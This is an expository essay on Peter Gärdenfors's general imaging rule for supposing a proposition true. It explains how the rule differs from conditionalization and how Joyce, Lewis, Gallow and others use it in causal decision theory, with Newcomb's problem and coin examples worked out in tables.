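# Gärdenfors's General Imaging and Its Role in Causal Decision Theory

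## Two ways of supposing that something is true

General imaging is a rule for working out how probable various things would be if some proposition were true. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors published it in 1982, generalizing a simpler rule of David Lewis's, and James Joyce later built a version of causal decision theory on it. Causal decision theory is the view that a rational agent evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Most people first encounter this view through a puzzle about two boxes, which also shows why a rule like Gärdenfors's is useful.

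The puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969 and named after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, you face a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. You know that a reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and that the opaque box holds the million if the guess was that you would take only that box, and nothing if the guess was that you would take both.

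| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If a spectator who cannot see into the opaque box learns that you took only that box, she should become nearly certain that you are a millionaire, because the predictor is seldom wrong. But she can also ask how much you would get if you were to take only the opaque box. As Schwarz (2018) observes in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, this supposition holds the contents fixed, so you would get a million if the box is in fact full and nothing if it is in fact empty. Her uncertainty about the answer is just her uncertainty about what is in the box.

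English marks the difference with the mood of the verb, as in "If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, somebody else did" and "If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, probably nobody would have." Both sentences are reasonable, and both suppose the same proposition, that Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*. Schwarz, who also uses this example, gives another in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*. If it turned out that the government never bailed out the banks and only made everyone believe that it had, you would not conclude that the banks went bankrupt, since you can see that they are still there. Yet you may well think that some of them would have gone bankrupt if the government hadn't bailed them out.

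The two main schools of decision theory disagree about which kind of supposition to use. Evidential decision theorists calculate an act's value with probabilities conditional on the act, which are the probabilities you would have on learning that you had done it. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis summarized their advice as "make the news you like best", and he thought it was bad advice, fit for an ostrich. Causal decision theorists, including Lewis, use the probabilities of what the act would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory favors taking one box, while causal decision theory favors taking both.

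### Conditionalization and its limits

The first kind of supposing has a standard mathematical treatment. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and for simplicity we assume there are finitely many. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. A person's credences, or degrees of belief, form a probability function P, which gives each world a number from 0 to 1 so that the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in it.

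To conditionalize on a proposition A is to replace the old probability of every proposition C with

P(C|A) = P(C and A) / P(A).

You set the probability of every world where A is false to 0, then multiply the probabilities of the remaining worlds by the same factor so that they again add up to 1. This is the usual account of how a rational person responds to learning A and nothing more.

The formula is undefined when P(A) is zero, because it divides by P(A). Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, explained this limitation in terms of bets. The conditional probability of C given A sets fair odds for a bet on C that is called off if A turns out false. If everyone already knows that A is false, there is no bet to set odds for. But people still have opinions about such cases. Stalnaker's example was the belief that John F. Kennedy would very probably have won the 1964 election if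 he had not been assassinated. A person can have good reason to believe this while being certain that Kennedy was assassinated.

Newcomb's problem raises a different difficulty. Before you decide, you may give some credence to each act, and the formula then works. But it gives the probability that the box is full given the news that you took only that box, not the probability that it would be full if you were to take only that box.

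### What Lewis proved in 1976

Conditional sentences might help explain the second kind of supposing, since asking how likely C is on the supposition that A seems much the same as asking how likely it is that if A, then C. In 1970, Stalnaker proposed that the probability of a conditional equals the conditional probability, P(C|A), whenever the latter is defined.

Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities*, proved that the probability of a conditional cannot always equal the corresponding conditional probability, whatever "if" means. Let A → C be the conditional, and suppose that its probability equals P(C|A) for every probability function P that gives A a positive probability. Choose a P that gives both "A and C" and "A and not C" positive probability.

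Since the equation is supposed to hold for every probability function, it must hold for the function that results from conditionalizing P on C. There C is certain, so A → C has probability 1. It must also hold for the function that results from conditionalizing P on not-C, and there A → C has probability 0. But the probability of any proposition is an average of its probability given C and its probability given not-C, with P(C) and P(not-C) as the weights. So

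P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).

By hypothesis, P(A → C) also equals P(C|A), so P(C|A) = P(C), which means that A makes no difference to how likely C is. Lewis tested this with a fair die. If A is the proposition that an even number comes up and C is the proposition that a six does, then P(C|A) is 1/3 but P(C) is 1/6. The equation therefore fails for any language rich enough to describe three mutually exclusive possibilities. Philosophers call this a triviality result because the equation can hold only in a trivial language.

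Schwarz's *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, a commentary on an abandoned textbook manuscript, shows that Lewis himself proposed equating the probability of a conditional with the corresponding conditional probability seven years before he refuted the equation.

The "probability" he gave to conditionals in that manuscript does not obey the ordinary rules of probability, which the proof above relies on. Several current accounts of conditionals avoid the proof's conclusion in the same way. Anyone who treats conditionals as propositions with ordinary probabilities has to give up the equation.

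### Sharp imaging

Lewis worked out the probability of the kind of conditional that Stalnaker had defined. A Stalnaker conditional, "if A, then C", is true at a world w when C is true at the closest A-world to w, which is the world most similar to w among those where A is true. If A is true at w, the closest A-world is w itself.

*Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) gives a simple case in which the probability of the conditional "if A, then C" differs from the conditional probability P(C|A). There are four equally probable worlds. A is true at two of them, and C is true at just one of those two, so P(C|A) is 1/2. If the closest A-world to both of the worlds where A is false is the one where C is false, the conditional is true at only one world, and its probability is 1/4. If the closest is instead the A-world where C is true, the conditional is true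 at three worlds, and its probability is 3/4. The difference arises because the conditional's probability depends on similarity between worlds, which is not part of the ratio formula for P(C|A).

Lewis introduced imaging to find the probability that does take account of it. His original version, sharp imaging, goes like this:

1. For each world w, find the closest A-world to w.
2. Move the whole of w's probability to that world. A world where A is true keeps what it has.
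3. Add up what each A-world now holds. The result is the image of P on A, written P_A.

P_A(v) is the sum of P(w) over all worlds w whose closest A-world is v. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) quotes Lewis's remark that probability is "moved around, but not created or destroyed". The total therefore stays at 1.

His own example has three worlds, w1, w2 and w3, each with probability 1/3. A is true at w1 and w2 and false at w3, and the closest A-world to w3 is w2.

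| World | Is A true there? | Original probability | After conditionalizing on A | After imaging on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| w2 | Yes | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| w3 | No | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods reduce the probability of w3 to zero. Conditionalization in effect splits w3's 1/3 equally between w1 and w2, since they started out equal, while imaging moves all of it to w2.

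The example also shows how imaging answers the question about conditionals. Let C be true at w2 only. "If A, then C" is true at w2 and also at w3, because the closest A-world to w3 is w2. Its probability is therefore 2/3, which is also the probability that imaging gives to C. The two values match because a Stalnaker conditional is true at exactly the worlds whose probability ends up on a C-world, so the two sums have the same terms. Lewis's theorem is that, whenever A is possible, the probability of the Stalnaker conditional equals P_A(C).

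### Two kinds of minimal change

Both methods make A certain, and Lewis thought each does so with the smallest possible change to the original credences, though in a different sense of "smallest".

Conditionalization preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities. You began by thinking w1 and w2 equally likely, and you still do. Imaging makes w2 twice as likely as w1, though nothing about the supposition counts against w1. But imaging avoids what Lewis calls "gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds". Conditionalization does move probability this way, since it gives half of w3's probability to w1 even though w2 resembles w3 more.

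Which disturbance matters depends on what you are doing. If you learn that A is true, then w3 was never the actual world, and it doesn't matter which worlds it resembles. But if you ask what would be so if A were true, w3 may well be the actual world, and you need to know which A-worlds are most like it. Lewis held that a person who really comes to believe A should conditionalize if possible, and that the reasons for doing so are also reasons against imaging. This is hard to reconcile with Eva and Hartmann's remark that Lewis treated imaging as a possible way of responding to evidence. They take no position on whether it is one. They do mention empirical studies in which a form of imaging fits how people actually revise their beliefs, though people may not reason as they should.

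In Newcomb's problem, imaging gives the answer the spectator wanted. It moves the probability of each world where you take both boxes to the closest world where you take only the opaque box. If the opaque box has the same contents in both worlds, whether empty or full, the probability that the million is inside does not change.

That "if" matters because the rule itself doesn't specify which worlds are close. It would allow us to count a world as closer when the predictor is right in it, even if the contents of the box differ there. Schwarz describes a common answer that draws on work about counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would happen if something were so. The relevant worlds usually share the actual world's history until shortly before the supposed event, and then follow the same laws of nature. The predictor either filled the box or left it empty before you chose, so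 its contents are part of that shared history.

### The coin that nobody tossed

Sharp imaging requires every world to have exactly one closest A-world, because it moves each world's whole probability to that A-world. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) describes this uniqueness assumption as crucial to the procedure, but it is also the hardest part to believe.

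Suppose you have a coin in your pocket that you never toss. If you had tossed it, it might have landed heads and it might have landed tails. Sharp imaging does not allow that answer about any single world, because it moves all of the actual world's probability to one world where you toss the coin, and the coin lands one way there. Someone who knew everything about the actual world would then have to be certain of the result of a toss that never happened. Schwarz finds this implausible. You could know the physics of tossing and the complete state of the universe at every moment, and still not know how the coin would have landed.

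A defender of uniqueness can reply that there is a closest world, but we don't know which it is. If we divide our credence evenly between worlds whose closest toss lands heads and worlds whose closest toss lands tails, imaging gives heads the correct probability of 1/2. This reply works for everyday purposes, but it requires a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed, beyond all the facts about coins, hands and physical laws. Few people will want to believe in such a fact unless they already need it. Lewis didn't believe in it, and his own theory of counterfactuals allowed several worlds to tie for closest.

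Keeping the conditionals but giving up the assumption of a unique closest world makes matters worse. If a counterfactual is true only when its consequent holds at all the closest worlds, then "if you tossed the coin, it would land heads" and "if you tossed the coin, it would land tails" are both false. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows how this affects the earliest causal decision theories, which weighted each outcome by the probability of such a conditional. Suppose you are offered, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100, but if it is indeterminate which, the conditionals for both losses have probability zero. Both losses then get zero weight, so the bet has a value of zero and the theory permits you to take it.

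The probabilities of conditionals can therefore sum to less than 1 in cases where an agent needs them to sum to 1. Gärdenfors kept Lewis's idea of moving probability to the closest worlds but dropped the requirement that all of a world's probability move to a single world. When you suppose that you had tossed the coin, about half of the actual world's probability can go to worlds where it lands heads, about half to worlds where it lands tails, and a tiny remainder to worlds where it lands on its edge.

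## The general imaging rule and Gärdenfors's theorem

To turn Gärdenfors's idea into a formula, we have to say how each world's probability divides. Leitgeb, in *Imaging all the People*, does this with a transfer function, T. The number T_A(w, v) is the share of world w's probability that goes to world v when we image on A. Each share is between 0 and 1, and the shares from any one world add up to 1. The image of P on A is then

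P_A(v) = Σ_w P(w) × T_A(w, v),

where the sum runs over all the worlds w. The new probability of v is the total of what comes to it from every world, including v itself.

The rule usually has two further conditions. First, all the shares go to worlds where A is true, so A ends up with probability 1. Second, a world w where A is already true keeps its own probability, so T_A(w, w) = 1. If A is false at w, the shares go to the A-worlds closest to w. Sharp imaging is the special case in which each world gives all its probability to a single world.

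Leitgeb drops the first condition, which lets him describe attempts that may fail. If someone grabs at a banana in a fruit basket with a 90 percent chance of getting it, 90 percent of the probability of a world with a banana in the basket moves to a world without one, and 10 percent stays. But when we suppose that A is true, we want A to be certain, so we will keep the condition.

Suppose you can't remember whether you tossed a coin last night. You think you probably didn't, but you have a faint memory of seeing tails. Let A be the proposition that you tossed the coin. We'll ignore the chance of its landing on its edge, and assume that the two worlds where you tossed it are equally close to the world where you didn't.

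| World | Your credence | After conditionalizing on A | After imaging on A with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed, heads | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Tossed, tails | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Not tossed | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging keeps the first two worlds' probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 and adds half of the third world's 0.6 to each. Heads therefore gets 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, whereas conditionalization gives it 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

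Both numbers are sensible. If you find out that you did toss the coin, your memory of tails is evidence about how it landed, and heads should seem unlikely. If you ask how the coin would have landed if you had tossed it, the memory matters only insofar as you may really have tossed it. If you didn't, heads and tails would have been equally likely. (Whether the shares should always be equal in such cases is a matter of dispute.)

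Now suppose you become certain that you never tossed the coin. Conditionalization is then undefined, because it divides by P(A), which is zero. The imaging formula doesn't divide by P(A), so it still assigns half of the probability to heads and half to tails. As Eva and Hartmann note, we can therefore use imaging to work out what we would believe on a supposition that we know to be false.

### Counterfactuals when the closest worlds tie

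Under sharp imaging, P_A(C) is the probability that the conditional "if A were true, C would be true" is true, but this can fail when closest worlds tie. On Lewis's truth conditions, "if you had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads at all the closest worlds where you toss it. The counterfactual is therefore true at the first world in the table, but false at the second and also at the third, where heads and tails tie. Its probability is 0.1, while the image probability of heads is 0.4.

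The matching counterfactual about tails has probability 0.3. The two probabilities add up to 0.4, although it is certain that the coin would have landed heads or tails. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* gives the general result. If we hold the antecedent fixed and vary the consequent, the probabilities of these conditionals form a belief function, which can give "heads or tails" more than the sum of what it gives to each.

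The same paper proves that, as long as every world has at least one closest A-world,

P(if A were true, C would be true) ≤ P_A(C).

To see why, take any world where the counterfactual is true. All of its closest A-worlds are C-worlds, so all of its probability ends up on C-worlds and counts towards P_A(C). But a world where the counterfactual is false may also contribute something, as the third world does in our example. The two sides are equal for every A and C only if each world has a single closest A-world. (This assumes that every world has some probability and that every closest world gets some share.)

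Applying the inequality to not-C also gives an upper limit on P_A(C), which is 1 minus the probability that C would be false if A were true. For heads the limit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so heads ends up with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7 however we divide the third world's probability.

If worlds can tie, we need another way to understand the image, and the simplest is as an average. For each world w, the sum of the shares that go to C-worlds is how likely C would be if A were true, given that w is the actual world. P_A(C) is the average of these sums, weighted by how likely you think each w is to be actual. Leitgeb mentions that we might take the sums to be chances, or objective probabilities, and the image to be an expected chance.

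### The theorem

In *Imaging and conditionalization* (1982), Gärdenfors showed that a single property separates general imaging from all other ways of revising probabilities. According to Leitgeb, Lewis's triviality results prompted this work, which Gärdenfors tried to formulate without possible worlds. Lewis referred to the manuscript in 1981, before it was published, and presented general imaging in terms of worlds, as most later authors have done.

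The property is linearity, or the preservation of mixtures. A mixture of two probability functions Q and R is a weighted average of them, aQ + (1 − a)R, where a is between 0 and 1. A revision rule is linear if revising the mixture gives the same result as revising Q and R separately and then mixing them with the same weights:

if P = aQ + (1 − a)R, then P_A = aQ_A + (1 − a)R_A.

Gärdenfors's theorem applies to any rule that takes a probability function P and a proposition that is true at some world, and returns a probability function. Such a rule is linear if and only if it is general imaging with a transfer function that is the same for every P.

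With finitely many worlds the proof is short. Start with general imaging and put the mixture into the formula:

P_A(v) = Σ_w [aQ(w) + (1 − a)R(w)] × T_A(w, v)
= a Σ_w Q(w) × T_A(w, v) + (1 − a) Σ_w R(w) × T_A(w, v)
= aQ_A(v) + (1 − a)R_A(v).

So general imaging is linear. For the converse, we need to find a transfer function for any linear rule. For each world w, let D_w be the probability function that gives w probability 1, and let T_A(w, v) be the probability of v after the rule revises D_w on A. The revised function is a probability function, so the shares from w add up to 1.

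Any probability function P is a mixture of these functions, with each D_w weighted by P(w). In the coin example, your credences are 0.1 times certainty of the first world, plus 0.3 times certainty of the second, plus 0.6 times certainty of the third. Linearity for two functions extends to any finite number, since we can mix them in one at a time. So when we revise P, the probability of v becomes

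Σ_w P(w) × T_A(w, v),

which is the formula for general imaging.

The proof shows that linearity is a strong condition. Once we have decided how people who know which world is actual should revise their credences, linearity determines how everyone else should revise theirs.

It also shows that linearity does not require closeness. A rule that moved all probability to the world where the coin lands heads, even from the world where it lands tails, would be linear. So would a rule that left everyone's credences unchanged and didn't make A certain. We need separate conditions to rule these out. Joyce (2010), in *Causal reasoning and backtracking*, includes closeness in his statement of the theorem, which says that general imaging is the only operation that both moves each world's probability to its closest A-worlds and preserves mixtures.

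### A second opinion about the coin

Suppose your friend has credences of 0.6 that you tossed the coin and got heads, 0.2 that you tossed it and got tails, and 0.2 that you didn't toss it. Imaging with equal shares gives your friend a probability of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for heads, and conditionalization gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If you average your original credences with your friend's, using equal weights, you get 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4.

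| Probability of heads | You | Your friend | Revise, then average | Average, then revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging with equal shares | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Conditionalization | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | about 0.583 |

Conditionalization gives two answers because it divides by P(A), and you and your friend start with different values of P(A). You gave a probability of 0.4 to the coin having been tossed, and your friend gave it 0.8. If you average first, your friend's view of heads therefore gets twice the weight of yours, whereas both views count equally if you conditionalize first.

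Conditionalization would be a kind of imaging if we let the shares depend on P. We would divide the third world's probability between the first two in proportion to the credence they already have. For you, a quarter of it would go to heads, and for your friend three quarters. Boutilier (1993), in *The Probability of a Possibility*, defines generalized imaging in this broader way and concludes, contrary to Gärdenfors, that it is compatible with conditionalization. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which covers only shares that are the same for everyone. Joyce calls that restriction a hidden assumption of the proof, and he later rejected it.

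### Certainties

Conditionalization, unlike imaging, preserves certainty. If you are certain of something and then conditionalize on A, where P(A) is above zero, you remain certain of it, because conditionalization multiplies the probabilities of A-worlds by a common factor and so leaves a world that starts at 0 at 0. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *On Probabilistic Representation of Nonprobabilistic Belief Revision*, state this property as a principle called Preservation.

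Imaging can violate it. Suppose you find the coin on the table with tails up, and you know that nobody has touched it since last night. Either you tossed it and it landed tails, or it was lying there all along. Your credences are now 0 that you tossed it and it landed heads, 0.4 that you tossed it and it landed tails, and 0.6 that you didn't toss it. If you learn that you did toss it, you should still think that it didn't land heads, and conditionalization keeps the probability of heads at 0. But imaging with equal shares raises it to 0.3.

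0.3 is a reasonable answer to what would have happened, because you think it 60 percent likely that you didn't toss the coin, and in that case it would have had an even chance of landing heads if you had tossed it. But 0.3 would be absurd as a response to evidence, and Eva and Hartmann report that some philosophers therefore deny that imaging is a way of responding to evidence at all.

A result of Gärdenfors's, which Lindström and Rabinowicz discuss, helps explain why imaging can't avoid this. A rule is monotonic if being certain of more things beforehand never makes you certain of fewer things afterwards. General imaging is monotonic because ruling out more worlds before you image leaves fewer worlds for probability to come from, and since the shares are fixed, the probability can't reach any new worlds.

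But a rule that makes A certain can't both be monotonic and preserve certainties. Say Ann is certain that the coin didn't land heads and Bob is certain that it didn't land tails, though each thinks you may have tossed it. Carol is certain that you didn't toss it, so she is certain of everything that Ann or Bob is certain of. Now let all three suppose A, that you did toss it. If the rule preserves certainties, Ann still rules out heads and Bob still rules out tails. If it is also monotonic, Carol must rule out both, which leaves no way for the coin to have landed. Imaging avoids this contradiction by letting Ann and Bob lose their certainties, and conditionalization avoids it because it is undefined for Carol, whose P(A) is zero.

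### Pooling opinions and learning of a change

Leitgeb applied the theorem to a problem about groups. The simplest way to combine several people's credences is to take a weighted average, which is called linear pooling. When the group gets new evidence, its members can revise their credences and then pool them, or pool them and then revise the result. If they revise by conditionalizing, the order usually makes a difference, as it did with the coin.

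Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, review the reasons for wanting the order of pooling and learning not to matter. One is that a person could otherwise influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose information. If the group pools by taking a weighted average of its members' credences, Gärdenfors's theorem implies that general imaging is the only learning rule for which the order never matters, whatever the credences and weights, provided that all members use the same transfer function. With geometric pooling, which multiplies credences instead of adding them, the order doesn't matter for conditionalization but does for imaging. No way of pooling that yields a single probability function makes the order irrelevant for both.

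This is of little use unless people sometimes have reason to respond to news by imaging. Leitgeb argues that they do when the news is that the world has changed. He imagines two people who are unsure what is in a fruit basket.

| Contents | First person | Second person | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple and a banana | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A pear | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| An apple | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

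They then hear from someone reliable that there is no banana in the basket. If the speaker has no interest in fruit, the listeners have learned something about an unchanged basket and should conditionalize. This rules out one of the two ways for there to be an apple, so the averaged probability of an apple falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if they average first, and to 7/20 if they conditionalize first.

But suppose they know that the speaker loves bananas and would have taken any that was there. If the basket used to hold an apple and a banana, it now holds just an apple, so they should use sharp imaging, which here moves the probability of the first possibility to the third. The probability of an apple remains 1/2 whichever order they proceed in, as it should, since taking a banana doesn't affect the apple. The two people can use the same transfer function because they both know what happens when someone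 takes a banana out of a basket. If people disagreed about such causal matters, the order might affect the result.

Computer scientists had already drawn a similar distinction for beliefs that don't come in degrees. They use one theory, revision, for new information about a static world, and another, update, for news that the world has changed. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) compared these theories with the probabilistic rules by counting a proposition as believed when its probability is high enough. They found conditions under which conditionalization fits revision and sharp imaging fits update, but apparently none for the opposite pairings.

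A defender of conditionalization can object that the two people learn different things in the two cases. In the second, they learn that the speaker has removed any banana there was. If each world includes the contents of the basket before and after, they can conditionalize on the removal and reach the same result as imaging. Leitgeb replies that the message itself may be the same in both cases, and that the set of worlds would have to be much more complicated. These are reasons to find imaging convenient, but they don't show that conditionalization would go wrong.

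The objection has less force against imaging as a way of supposing. Stewart and Ojea Quintana cite Diaconis and Zabell's result that, with finitely many worlds, we can always redescribe a revision as conditionalization on a richer set of possibilities, provided that no world goes from zero probability to a positive one. The example of the coin lying tails up does not meet this condition, because heads goes from 0 to 0.3. To cover such cases we need a broader notion of conditional probability. *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* (2000) uses a notion defined even for conditions with zero probability, and proves that imaging on A is always equivalent to conditionalizing in this broader sense on some proposition that entails A.

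## Causal expected utility calculated by imaging

The earliest causal decision theory used probabilities of conditionals. Stalnaker suggested it in a 1972 letter to Lewis as a way of handling Newcomb's problem, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. On their formula, the expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = Σ_O P(if A were done, O would result) × u(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the utility u(O) measures how much you value the outcome O. We'll measure utility in dollars.

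The formula works only if each act has a definite outcome that it would lead to. That is why it wrongly gives a value of 0 to the $100 bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Some theories of indeterminacy let us say that you would lose either $99 or $100, though neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true. Gallow points out that this doesn't help, because the formula uses the probabilities of the separate conditionals.

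Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce avoided the problem by using the image of P on A to weight the worlds:

U(A) = Σ_w P_A(w) × u(w).

With equal shares, half the probability goes to worlds where you take the bet and lose $99, and half to worlds where you take it and lose $100. The bet is worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, so you should decline it.

The weights in this formula always add up to 1, because an image is a probability function. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, shows what goes wrong when they don't. Sobel sometimes used a special conditional that counts a new state of affairs only if the act would cause it. An entire world, including its past, is hardly an effect of anything you do now, so the formula, read strictly, counts only the worlds where you actually perform the act. Suppose you can have either a dollar or fifty cents, and you are 90 percent sure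 that you will take the fifty cents. The dollar gets a value of 10 cents and the fifty cents a value of 45 cents, so the formula ranks the smaller sum higher. Schwarz doubts that Sobel meant anything so crazy, but any shortfall in the weights pulls an act's value towards zero.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make, and you give each act a credence of 1/2. We image on taking one box by moving the probability of each world where you take both boxes to the world where you take one box and the opaque box has the same contents.

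| World | Payoff | Your credence | Conditional on one box | Imaged on one box | Conditional on both | Imaged on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million inside | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, nothing inside | $0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, million inside | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, nothing inside | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
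| **Expected payoff** | | | **$990,000** | **$500,000** | **$11,000** | **$501,000** |

Conditional probabilities favor one box by $979,000, and imaging favors both boxes by $1,000.

That $1,000 lead doesn't depend on how likely you think you are to take both boxes. If you become 99 percent sure that you will, you should also become nearly sure that the opaque box is empty, and the values fall to $19,800 for taking one box and $20,800 for taking both.

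### What the closest worlds must share

Imaging favors taking both boxes here only because we held the contents of the opaque box fixed. If we held the predictor's accuracy fixed instead, the 0.495 from the world where you take both boxes and the opaque one is empty would go to the world where you take one box and find the million. That world would then have probability 0.99, and the expected payoffs would be $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, as in evidential decision theory.

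The closeness relation is therefore what makes the theory causal. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, requires imaging to satisfy P_A(S) = P(S) if you are certain that your acts have no causal influence on a state S. When an act does have an influence, the probability should change to reflect it. In Fusco's example, learning that you own a Rolex instead of a Timex is evidence that you are rich, so conditionalizing on having a Rolex raises the probability that you are rich. But buying one would make you poorer, so imaging on having a Rolex lowers that probability.

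Ordinary conditionals don't always follow this rule. Someone standing on a high roof might say, "I don't have a death wish, so if I were to jump, there would be a safety net." Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, accepts that this can be true, because we can hold the speaker's good sense fixed and let the net vary. When we make decisions, though, we need to hold fixed that there is no net.

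The relevant notion of causation is influence over whether something happens. Suppose you want a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it if you don't throw yours. If you do, your rock will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breaking, but the window will break whatever you do. Imaging therefore gives the broken window a probability of 1 on either supposition, and throwing would only waste effort. Gallow uses this case to answer Brian Hedden, who argued that a theory on which you should not throw should be called "counterfactual" rather than "causal" decision theory.

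### Trouble with determinism

It is hard to hold fixed everything you can't influence if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the laws and the initial conditions of the universe settle what you do. In any world where you do something else, either the universe began differently or there is a miracle, meaning an event that violates our laws. Lewis thought the closest worlds contain a small miracle, while others think they have a slightly different past.

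Gallow adapts two betting problems from Arif Ahmed to show that both views lead to trouble. In the first, you are certain there are no miracles. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take bet a. But suppose the closest worlds where you choose differently contain a miracle, and you give each choice a credence of 1/2. Then bet a has a value of 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5, and bet b has a value of 0.5 × $11 + 0.5 × $1 = $6. The second problem, a similar bet on the initial conditions, raises the same difficulty for those who let the past vary.

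Adam Elga turned this kind of difficulty into a proof, which Fusco restates. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that you are confident is true. You can raise your hand or keep it down, and you consider two separate bets:

- **A bet on the theory.** If you raise your hand, you win a prize if D is true. If you keep it down, you win the same prize if D is false. It seems that you should raise your hand.
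- **A bet on the past.** You get a million dollars if H is true, where H says that the universe began in a state that leads, according to D, to your raising your hand. You also get a thousand dollars if you keep your hand down. Since you can't affect how the universe began, causal decision theorists say that you should keep it down.

On the supposition that you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is. On the supposition that you keep it down, H can be true only if D is false. Write P_R and P_K for your probabilities on the two suppositions. To favor raising your hand in the bet on the theory, you need P_R(D) to be greater than P_K(not-D). But then

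P_R(H) ≥ P_R(D) > P_K(not-D) ≥ P_K(H).

So H is more likely on the supposition that you raise your hand, and if the bonus is small enough compared with the million, you should also raise it in the bet on the past. The argument doesn't depend on how we choose the closest worlds, or even on whether we use imaging.

Fusco replies that the proof assumes you evaluate both bets with the same credences. As you deliberate, your credences change about what you will do and about anything correlated with your choice. In her example, you live in Hoboken and can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you start out 75 percent confident that she expected you to stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As you settle on staying, you become surer that the money is in Hoboken.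 But if your only decision were a Newcomb problem in which going to Secaucus earned you a bonus, you would settle on going. So you could reasonably choose differently in the two cases even if you started with the same credences.

This shows how a causal decision theorist can accept Elga's mathematics and still give different advice about the two bets. The drawback is that the right choice can depend on what you already expect to do. If you started out less than 60 percent confident that the predictor expected you to stay in Hoboken, you should get on the bus.

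Gallow wants to hold both the laws and the initial conditions fixed. He represents a decision with a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which. To suppose that you choose differently, we change the variable for your choice and leave alone everything it doesn't influence. Your choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so bet a is worth $10, bet b is worth $1, and you should take bet a. Gallow must then give up the natural principle about conditionals that if two things would be true, anything they jointly entail would be true too. The unchanged laws and past entail your original choice, so by that principle you would still make it even if you chose differently.

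His approach doesn't work with general imaging if worlds are complete ways things might be. Imaging has to move probability to some possible world, and there is no possible world with the same deterministic laws and the same beginning in which you choose differently. We could instead use coarser "worlds" that record only your choice, whether a miracle occurs and how much you win, but these would not be complete possibilities.

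### Joyce's common framework

Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, argued in 1999 that evidential and causal decision theory are two versions of a single theory. Let P(S‖A) be the probability of S on the supposition that A, without saying yet which kind of supposition we mean. The value of an act is then

V(A) = Σ_S P(S‖A) × u(A, S),

where S ranges over possible states of the world and u(A, S) is the utility of what A would produce in S. If we suppose A by conditionalizing, we get Richard Jeffrey's formula for evidential decision theory. If we use causal probabilities, such as those given by imaging, we get causal decision theory.

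Joyce derives this from a broader formula for the value of any proposition X on the supposition that A:

V(X‖A) = Σ_S [P(S and X‖A) / P(X‖A)] × u(A, S).

In Newcomb's problem, let A be taking one box and X be the proposition that the million is inside. Under imaging, the supposition that you take one box is worth $500,000. If you learned within that supposition that the million was inside, the value of the supposition would rise to $1,000,000, which is V(X‖A). The value of the act is V(A‖A), since A is certain on the supposition that A. Joyce concludes that Jeffrey was right that all value is a kind of news value, but that only an act's news value under a causal supposition should guide choice.

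Joyce also wanted to give causal decision theory a better foundation. Decision theorists often defend a formula for expected utility with a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose beliefs and preferences meet certain conditions will behave as if she were maximizing expected utility as the formula defines it. Joyce admired Ethan Bolker's theorem for evidential decision theory. Brad Armendt had published one for causal decision theory in 1986, but Joyce found no existing theorem for the causal theory fully acceptable. He thought people therefore had to choose between causal decision theory, which gave the right answers but lacked a good foundation, and evidential decision theory, which had a good foundation but sometimes gave wrong answers.

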